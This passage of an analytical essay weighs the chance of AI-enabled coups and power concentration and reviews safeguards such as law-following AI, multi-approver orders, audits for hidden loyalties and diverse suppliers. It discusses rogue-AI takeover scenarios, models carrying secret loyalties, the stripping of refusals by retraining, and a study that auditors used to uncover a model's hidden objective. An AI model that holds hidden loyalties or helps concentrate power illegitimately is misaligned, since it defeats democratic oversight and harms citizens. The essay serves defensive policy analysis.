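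Forethought's *AGI and World Government* weakly favours a government-led project over a private one, because company boards were never designed to govern political power and a chief executive could outwit or collude with them. This is compatible with the seemingly opposing view above, because a private project might be more likely to end in autocracy if it came to dominate the world, but much less likely to become dominant.

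### How the numbers are made

The 23% figure combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can help keep an author's beliefs consistent, but it adds no new evidence. The article also gives wide ranges, so the difference between 23% and 20% or 30% isn't meaningful.

People usually estimate this probability by breaking a route to small-group rule into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For example, a president allied with an AI company might need the company to get far ahead of its rivals, its leaders to cooperate, the courts and Congress to fail to stop them, the army to go along, and the new regime to last. If each step has probability p, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is p⁵.

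| Probability of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Few people could say with confidence whether a step like "the courts fail" has a 70% or 80% chance of happening, but using 80% instead of 70% for every step nearly doubles the overall estimate.

Each step's probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. A war scare might make Congress more deferential, the army more automated and the company more cooperative all at once. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense, with each of the five steps at 90%, or calm, with each at 50%. The average for each step is 70%, and multiplying five of those averages gives 17%, but the actual chance of all five steps is (59% + 3%) / 2, or about 31%. Multiplying average probabilities as if the steps were unrelated therefore tends to give an answer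 that is too low.

An estimate also depends on how its author divides up the problem. Authors multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen, but add the probabilities of separate routes to the same outcome. An author who thinks of many routes will therefore tend to reach a higher total than one who thinks of many obstacles, even if they know the same facts.

Other estimates often concern a different outcome. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* estimates a more than 50% chance that the world is heading toward stable autocracy by default. An autocracy could have a ruling class of thousands, so this figure doesn't directly contradict the 23%. The post relies on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027, and its author expects it to be wrong in specific ways.

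*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, objects to discussing catastrophe in terms of such probabilities. It calls for examining the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. That is a good reason to distrust the 23%, but less of a reason to ignore the list of routes, which begins the kind of examination the article calls for.

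### How hard is it to seize military power?

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that many AI researchers underestimate the physical obstacles to a takeover. He is writing about rogue AI systems that try to overthrow governments on their own behalf. They could take over existing weapons, build new ones, or get political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down. He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

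Two of his conditions apply only to rogue AI. The AI would have to want power, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the means. A human plotter already wants power, and a president already lawfully commands the armed forces.

Steckler's points about logistics also apply to some human plotters. The American armed forces have more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Soldiers guard and operate most of their equipment, which isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

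The head of an AI company would face the same problem, because he couldn't hack into a locked armoury either. A president wouldn't need to hack into it, because the people with the keys already take his orders, though he would need them to keep obeying once the orders became illegal. Steckler's argument therefore gives some independent support to the view that heads of government are more dangerous than company leaders.

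Slow military procurement would also obstruct a president who wanted machines instead of soldiers who might refuse orders. Steckler notes that even the drones the military calls AI-enabled need crews to launch them. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10, a ground-attack plane, but some were still flying in 2025, partly because Congress kept blocking their retirement. The president would also need Congress to fund a robot army.

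These delays are a strong objection to Christiano's fear that AI could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as next year. Armies that took decades to give up horses are unlikely to hand their weapons over to AI in 12 months. The delays are a weaker objection to an estimate that covers the rest of the century, since a 30-year delay would still leave more than 40 years. Christiano also expects AI to have advantages in persuasion and in developing new weapons, which wouldn't depend on the army buying anything.

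A coup also rarely requires defeating the whole army. American troops in Germany or Japan could do little about events in Washington on the first night, and officers everywhere would be trying to guess who would win. Human plotters usually succeed by getting forces to stand down, the third of Steckler's methods.

*Against Against Handover* argues that once machines have replaced soldiers, a president who commands the machines can stage a coup whenever he likes. Steckler mostly argues that the army will automate slowly and incompletely, so both could be right. The important disagreement is over how many soldiers a leader will still need in, say, 2045.

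### What the history of coups can show

In "Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Rich, long-established democracies barely appear in this record. "Modernization: Theories and Facts" (1997), by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, examined every kind of democratic collapse between 1950 and 1990. Democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975, the year before its army seized power, lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed.

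These 736 years without a collapse don't prove that the risk is negligible. If each country had a yearly risk r, the chance of seeing no collapse would be (1 − r)^736. That chance is still 5% when r is about 0.4%, which adds up to a risk of about 26% between now and 2100. A yearly risk of 0.1% fits the record much better and adds up to about 7%. So the record suggests that a country like the United States would probably remain a democracy for the rest of the century if nothing important changed, but it can't rule out a risk as large as 26%.

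The record also depends on what counts as a collapse. In May 1958, French officers in Algiers joined a revolt against the government in Paris, and paratroopers from Algeria took over Corsica. As the rebels prepared a landing near Paris, the National Assembly voted Charles de Gaulle into power and let him write a new constitution. France stayed a democracy, so the episode counts as a success, although the army had in effect chosen the government.

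Democracies can also fail without a coup. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote Hungary's constitution and brought much of the media under its allies' control. V-Dem, a research institute that rates countries' political systems, eventually stopped classing Hungary as a democracy. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites V-Dem's finding that autocracies now outnumber democracies, by 91 to 88, for the first time in 20 years. Almost 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic.

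Rose Hadshar, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, described to 80,000 Hours an even less visible way for democracy to fail. In her scenario, elections continue and AI makes voters richer, so they choose whoever offers the best benefits, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. A dataset of coups would not record this outcome or an autocracy overtaking the democracies, which is one of the two largest routes in the estimate.

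Coups have been rare in rich democracies partly because soldiers expected each other to refuse to take part. If AI removed the need for those soldiers, the past rate of coups would no longer be a good guide. Past coups alone wouldn't justify a figure like 23%, so anyone who believes it has to believe that AI will change something fundamental. Ruling the world would also be a much bigger change than a coup in one country. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

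### What should change our minds?

How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence is in one kind of future than in the other. A 23% chance means odds of 23 to 77. If we observed something twice as likely in a world heading for rule by a small group as in one that isn't, the odds would double to 46 to 77, or a probability of about 37%. If it were half as likely, the probability would fall to about 13%.

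A Chinese lead lasting a year or more would make the autocratic route more likely. The alliance route would look more likely if an American president got exclusive use of the best models, or if one company came to depend on his favour for its position. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence, because the company held out but a rival soon took the work.

A longer lead for one AI company over its rivals would also be a bad sign, because today's short leads make it hard for any one chief executive to gain exclusive power. But Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a leader who won over all three companies could deny that capacity to most rivals.

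The most useful evidence for judging Steckler's argument would be how quickly armed forces replace people. If drones still need pilots and launch crews in ten years, his scepticism will look justified. If a large army starts buying combat robots that one office can direct, the estimates should rise sharply, especially if soldiers no longer control the bases where the robots are stored.

Progress in making AI obedient would raise the chance of rule by a small group. The calculation that gave 9% assumed a 50% chance that AI would be obedient. Raising that to 90% and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the result to about 17%, because somebody would control superintelligence in more of the futures where it exists.

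## Which safeguards could keep the advantage under democratic control?

More obedient AI helps a small group take power only if that group gives the orders. Most proposed safeguards therefore try to change whom AI systems obey, or require several people to agree before anyone can use them for something drastic. Forethought's recommendations, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, are a good starting list. They include rules on how companies and governments may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to put more people in a position to object.

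| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who must act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Machines replace people who might have refused | AI companies, and governments as buyers | The order looks lawful, or somebody retrains the AI |
| Approval by several people | One person directs enough force for a coup | Legislatures and armed forces | The leader picks all the approvers |
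| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI secretly serves somebody else | AI companies and outside auditors | The company knows far more than the auditors |
| Several independent suppliers | One company's flaw or secret loyalty affects every system | Government buyers | The suppliers all build on the same model |
| Equal AI access for legislatures and courts | The executive outmatches everyone who could check it | AI companies, legislatures and courts | The executive cuts off access or ignores the ruling |
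| Protected reporting by staff | Nobody outside learns about an abuse | Legislatures and employers | No staff are left to report it |
| Published rules for government use | Nobody agrees in advance on what counts as abuse | Governments | The rules are vague or the exceptions are secret |

### A disputed election

Troops have helped settle disputed American elections. After the election of 1876, two men claimed to be governor of South Carolina. The Republican, Daniel Chamberlain, held on to the State House while federal soldiers guarded it, and gave up when President Hayes withdrew them in April 1877. In December 2020 somebody drafted an order for President Trump telling the defence secretary to seize voting machines. Trump never signed it, and the army's two most senior leaders said publicly that the military had no role in deciding an election.

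A future president could narrowly lose an election when 30% of the country's armed force is automated. In December he claims that fraud decided the result in three states, declares an insurrection there, and orders drones and ground robots to seize the ballots and clear the streets around the counting centres. If he needs half of all force on his side, as in the earlier calculation, he needs the support of 29% of the human forces if the machines obey him and 71% if they refuse.

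American law doesn't clearly forbid the whole order. The Insurrection Act of 1807 lets a president use the armed forces at home when he judges that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law in the usual way. The Supreme Court ruled in an 1827 case about a similar law that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Another federal law makes it a crime to station troops where an election is being held, except to repel armed enemies of the United States, but lawyers could dispute whether this covers a counting centre a month after the vote. Sending the machines might therefore be lawful even if much of what the president tells them to do is not.

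### Machines that refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents working for a government should obey their superiors only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but today's models can read laws in ordinary language. An agent could therefore look up the relevant statutes, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

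Existing law restrains officials partly through fear of punishment. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, but the people who carry out a president's orders can still go to prison unless the president pardons them. The threat of prison doesn't deter a machine, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI henchman to take the law into account only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

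They give a more ordinary example of what would be lost. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. The prisoner couldn't sue an AI warden, because it isn't a legal person. The medical staff were deceived, so in states where the government itself is immune, the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

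O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have governments test AI agents before using them, rather than rely on lawsuits afterward, and use only those that reach a minimum score for obeying the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents should obey the law even when told to break it. But a disputed election is rare and unlike most test questions, so a good score may not predict how an agent would act in one, and thousands of machines running the same model would all make the same mistake.

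In the election case, a law-following machine would probably go to the three states, because the Insurrection Act might permit it. It should then refuse to take ballots without a court order. The president could reply that he has secret evidence of foreign interference, which the machine couldn't check.

O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that, in a constitutional crisis, military AI could either follow its best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. If the AI stayed out, the president would have to win over 71% of the soldiers. But staying out wouldn't always protect democracy. When a crowd broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Congress needed more protection, which machines that stayed out of every crisis could not have provided. A narrower rule might work better. It would let machines guard a legislature at its request but never let them handle ballots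 or keep legislators out.

Anthropic has already written a related rule that its Claude models should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this rule and takes it seriously, but doubts that corporate ethics will survive pressure for profits.

Even a sincere rule is hard to enforce, because plotters can divide the planning of a coup into tasks that look like ordinary work. One official might ask for a map of the counting centres, another for the quickest routes, and a third for a speech about public order. Forethought therefore wants companies to log requests and review them together, alongside each user's job. It also warns that technical staff often retrain models for research, which can remove the models' refusals.

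In May 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still described law-following AI as "plausibly desirable". The research programme is promising, but nobody has shown that law-following AI would work in a constitutional crisis.

### Who else has to agree?

Forethought would send orders to military AI through several officials, or require several senior people to approve them, possibly with judges able to veto them. If three approvers each have a 30% chance of accepting an unlawful order and decide independently, the chance that all three accept it is

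0.3³ ≈ 3%.

The same rule would block some lawful orders. If each approver accepts a lawful order 95% of the time, about 14% of lawful orders would fail. Requiring only two of the three to agree would cut that to less than 1%, but about 22% of unlawful orders would then get through. Collecting three signatures would take too long when shooting down an incoming missile, but it is much more reasonable before using armed machines against the country's own citizens, where a few hours' delay usually matters less.

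The president must not be able to keep replacing the approvers. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next official in line dismissed him. If a president can try up to five people in each of the three posts, and each person has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that he fills all three with willing people is about 58%. If one approver is a judge he can't replace, that chance falls to about 21%.

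Congress would have a stronger legal case for such a rule than for trying to control a battle abroad, because the Constitution empowers it to provide for calling out the militia to suppress insurrections, and presidents rely on laws passed by Congress when they use troops at home. Congress could attach conditions to those laws, though presidents might object that the rule interferes with their command of the armed forces.

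The Pentagon is considering a more centralised structure for its autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that a memo had set deadlines for organising it. A single command could be good at buying and testing new weapons. If it also directed most of them, one commander and the president could control much of the automated force, which is what Forethought's rule is meant to prevent.

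### Finding hidden loyalties

An AI system could pass every test of obedience to the law and still contain a secret instruction to obey a president who has lost an election. The company that built it might have added the instruction as part of a deal with the president.

Auditors have had some success in finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only interact with the model, did not. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors see a company's models, training data and code. But a company trying to deceive its auditors might use superhuman AI to hide a goal, which the researchers did not do.

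Forethought suggests dividing the work of building a model among different teams, so that no executive can alter the whole process alone. It also wants companies to take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places. If somebody in the election case had replaced the approved model with a more obedient one, the new model's fingerprint would not match the stored one. This check would miss a secret loyalty that had been there from the start, so the fingerprint is useful only together with an audit.

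Using several suppliers limits the damage if both precautions fail. If three companies each supplied a third of the machines and one had betrayed the country, the president would secretly control 10% of all force instead of 30%. The other companies' systems could also monitor for suspicious behaviour. These protections fail if all three companies adapted the same model, or if the president bought only from a friend's company throughout his term.

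### What courts, Congress and staff would need

Courts may have very little time to rule on a disputed election. In December 2000 the Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* the day after it heard the arguments. A president with far better AI than anyone else could produce thousands of pages of plausible evidence of fraud overnight, and judges would need similar AI to check it in time. If AI that is good at political strategy is too risky to release publicly, Forethought wants companies to share it with their own employees and board members, auditors, and representatives of every party and of foreign governments. Giving judges access would mean adding courts to that list.

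Congress gave up some of its own expertise in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. The essay *Locked Down* argues that power should be shared between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders, even in measures taken for national security. Equal access would help Congress and the courts understand what was happening in the three states, but both institutions would still depend on other people to enforce their decisions.

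Staff might raise the alarm before the election. Somebody would have to ask engineers to remove the machines' refusals, and an engineer with legal protection and a safe way to contact Congress could report the request. But the official channels are not always independent of the president. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside government departments, in his first week back in office in 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

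*Liberty by Design* points out a more basic problem with automation, which is that a fully automated institution has no employees to tell the public about an abuse. Forethought proposes keeping human teams in charge of different stages of AI development and having AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Such an AI could expose a plot that no outsider knew about. It could also leak a legitimate secret by mistake, or be tricked by an enemy into raising a false alarm, so the alerts would have to go to people who could investigate quickly and keep a secret.

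Published rules could help even before anyone broke them. Singh's work on coups suggests that soldiers and officials often decide what to do by guessing what others will do. If they all know that the machines will not touch ballots, they have more reason to expect the president's plan to fail. A secret rule might restrain the machines equally well, but it would not discourage people from joining the president.

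The Pentagon has been publishing less. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that humans are always involved in critical decisions.

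### What the law already requires

Existing rules on military AI deal mainly with accidents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to make failures of autonomous weapons rarer and less harmful. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders must use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. But in the election case, the machines might work perfectly and still help to overturn the result. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon, so it wouldn't cover the Department of Homeland Security's machines.

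An official told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy did not prohibit any particular weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of military policy. A president who changed that policy could therefore have fully autonomous weapons without building new ones.

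According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to then review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing version has no specific testing rules for AI. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but each one gives a president a chance to loosen the rules.

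Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. That would help a Congress that was willing to act, but the Pentagon doesn't need congressional permission to issue a waiver.

State AI laws focus on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who raise concerns. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government." New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither state could use such a law to control the American armed forces, because the Supreme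 Court has held since 1819 that states can't control the federal government's lawful operations.

The European Union's AI Act binds public authorities as well as companies, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, the Act does cover a military system used for another purpose, such as law enforcement. If a European government used army robots to police a vote-counting centre, its opponents could argue that the Act applied, and the government would presumably reply that it was protecting national security.

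The laws that bind the American government most directly in the election case are much older than AI. They include the ban on troops at the polls and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using the army to enforce the law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Courts can also act quickly. In October 2025 a federal judge blocked Trump's deployment of the National Guard around Chicago within a week, and in December the Supreme Court refused, for the time being, to let it go ahead. Trump had not relied on the Insurrection Act, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen under that law.

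These laws restrain a president partly because officers don't want to commit crimes for him. No current American law requires a military machine to refuse an unlawful order, and neither does the voluntary White House accord. Congress could use a spending law to bar the Pentagon from buying armed machines until independent tests show that they refuse unlawful orders.

### Would safeguards lose the race?

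Safeguards take time and money, and Forethought accepts that overly cautious rules would be costly and easier to abandon. The risk to a lead depends on how much safeguards slow research. If the leader is seven months ahead and the follower's speed doesn't change, safeguards that slow the leader by 5% would shrink the lead by about 0.6 months a year, so it would last nearly 12 years. A 30% slowdown would erase it in under two years.

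Many of the safeguards would hardly affect research. Banning machines from seizing ballots would not help a foreign army, and publishing rules takes little work. Auditing and dividing work among teams take more time, and companies may be right to look for faster ways of doing them.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect competition to push governments into using AI agents even if they would rather wait. They present law-following AI as a way to adopt the technology without giving up legal limits. A country that hesitated to automate because it feared a coup might move faster once it had machines it could trust. These limits could also support the promises of restraint towards rivals that Patell and Guest propose, because foreign governments would have less to fear from forces that no single leader could misuse.

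The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China in advanced AI but will never beat it at centralisation. Colaresi's finding that democracies with strong oversight do better in international disputes supports this to some extent. But a centralised project might be faster for a few months, and a government that expected those months to be decisive would be tempted to risk centralising.

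### Could a president remove them?

A president can dismiss officials, rewrite directives and change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its restrictions on the use of Claude. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that they are still worth building. Other powerful people might defend the safeguards because they would lose influence without them. Many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, and safeguards can prevent such opportunities.

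Delay is more useful in an election dispute than in most other crises because the president's term ends at noon on 20 January, 73 to 79 days after the election. If a losing president needed 90 days to retrain the machines, test them and replace the people who objected, the term would end first. The machines would also need a reliable way to identify the new president, or both claimants might assert authority over them.

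A president could weaken the safeguards years in advance, removing them one by one during a war scare, when each change had a plausible military reason. Safeguards would be most useful against this if removing them required other people's agreement and attracted public attention. A statute meets both conditions better than a directive does, because repealing it requires a vote in Congress. The president could still break the law, but officers and engineers would then know that he was breaking it.

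Leaders may be more willing to accept limits before they know who will benefit from them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) recalls a 2017 memo in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever opposed a structure that would have let Elon Musk "become a dictator if you chose to". Musk himself had worried about other people getting such power. Forethought hopes that politicians will reason similarly, since either party could be in office when AI that could give someone such power first becomes available. That is a good argument for passing a law soon, but it will lose its force if one party comes to expect to be in control.

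### Who else should have the technology?

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives terrorists and foreign spies more chances to obtain it. Even the Bulletin's case for openness rules out giving unverified strangers AI that could help them make a pathogen.

Sharing access with a few independent groups may provide most of the protection. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of noticing misuse and raising the alarm. With five groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 97%. If each group also has a 2% chance a year of leaking the technology, expanding from five groups to 50 would raise the yearly risk of a leak from about 10% to 64% and do very little more to prevent a coup.

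How widely to share AI depends on what it can do. Forethought would keep weapons design secret from the public but have several government bodies oversee it. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. AI that is good at research would go to a company's employees and auditors, so that no executive could use it alone to give AI systems secret loyalties. Forethought would share AI for political strategy much more widely. Overseers don't always need a copy of the technology. A judge might only need records of how the president's officials had used it, and those would be much less useful to a thief than the technology itself.

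### Can a constitution bind so much power?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Devanshu Singh raise a deeper doubt in "Bounding Power ~∞" (2024), which Katzke and Futerman cite. Democracies grew out of a republican tradition of limiting rulers. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence might be so powerful that no effective limit on it seems believable. The best remaining hope might then be an "enlightened despotism", in which everyone depends on the ruler's goodwill.

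The history of nuclear weapons gives this doubt some support. Congress has left the decision to use them to the president alone for 80 years, so it may not manage to divide control over a greater power quickly.

The US Supreme Court has no army, but it can restrain a president who commands more than a million troops because enough soldiers and officials will follow the law when he doesn't. Constitutional limits therefore depend more on how the government's power is divided among people than on how great that power is. A superintelligence that obeyed one person would end that division. Several powerful systems with different suppliers, auditors and lines of command might preserve it, because a president would have to gain control of or defeat the others before he could use any one of them freely.

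This answer works only while the systems are roughly equal and don't cooperate against everyone else. If one became far more capable than the others, perhaps because AI research had suddenly accelerated, whoever controlled it could overpower the rest, and Deudney and Singh's doubt would be justified. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should avoid racing to build such a system. Even someone who rejects that advice has a reason to divide control early, while the people who would have to share it can still stop each other.
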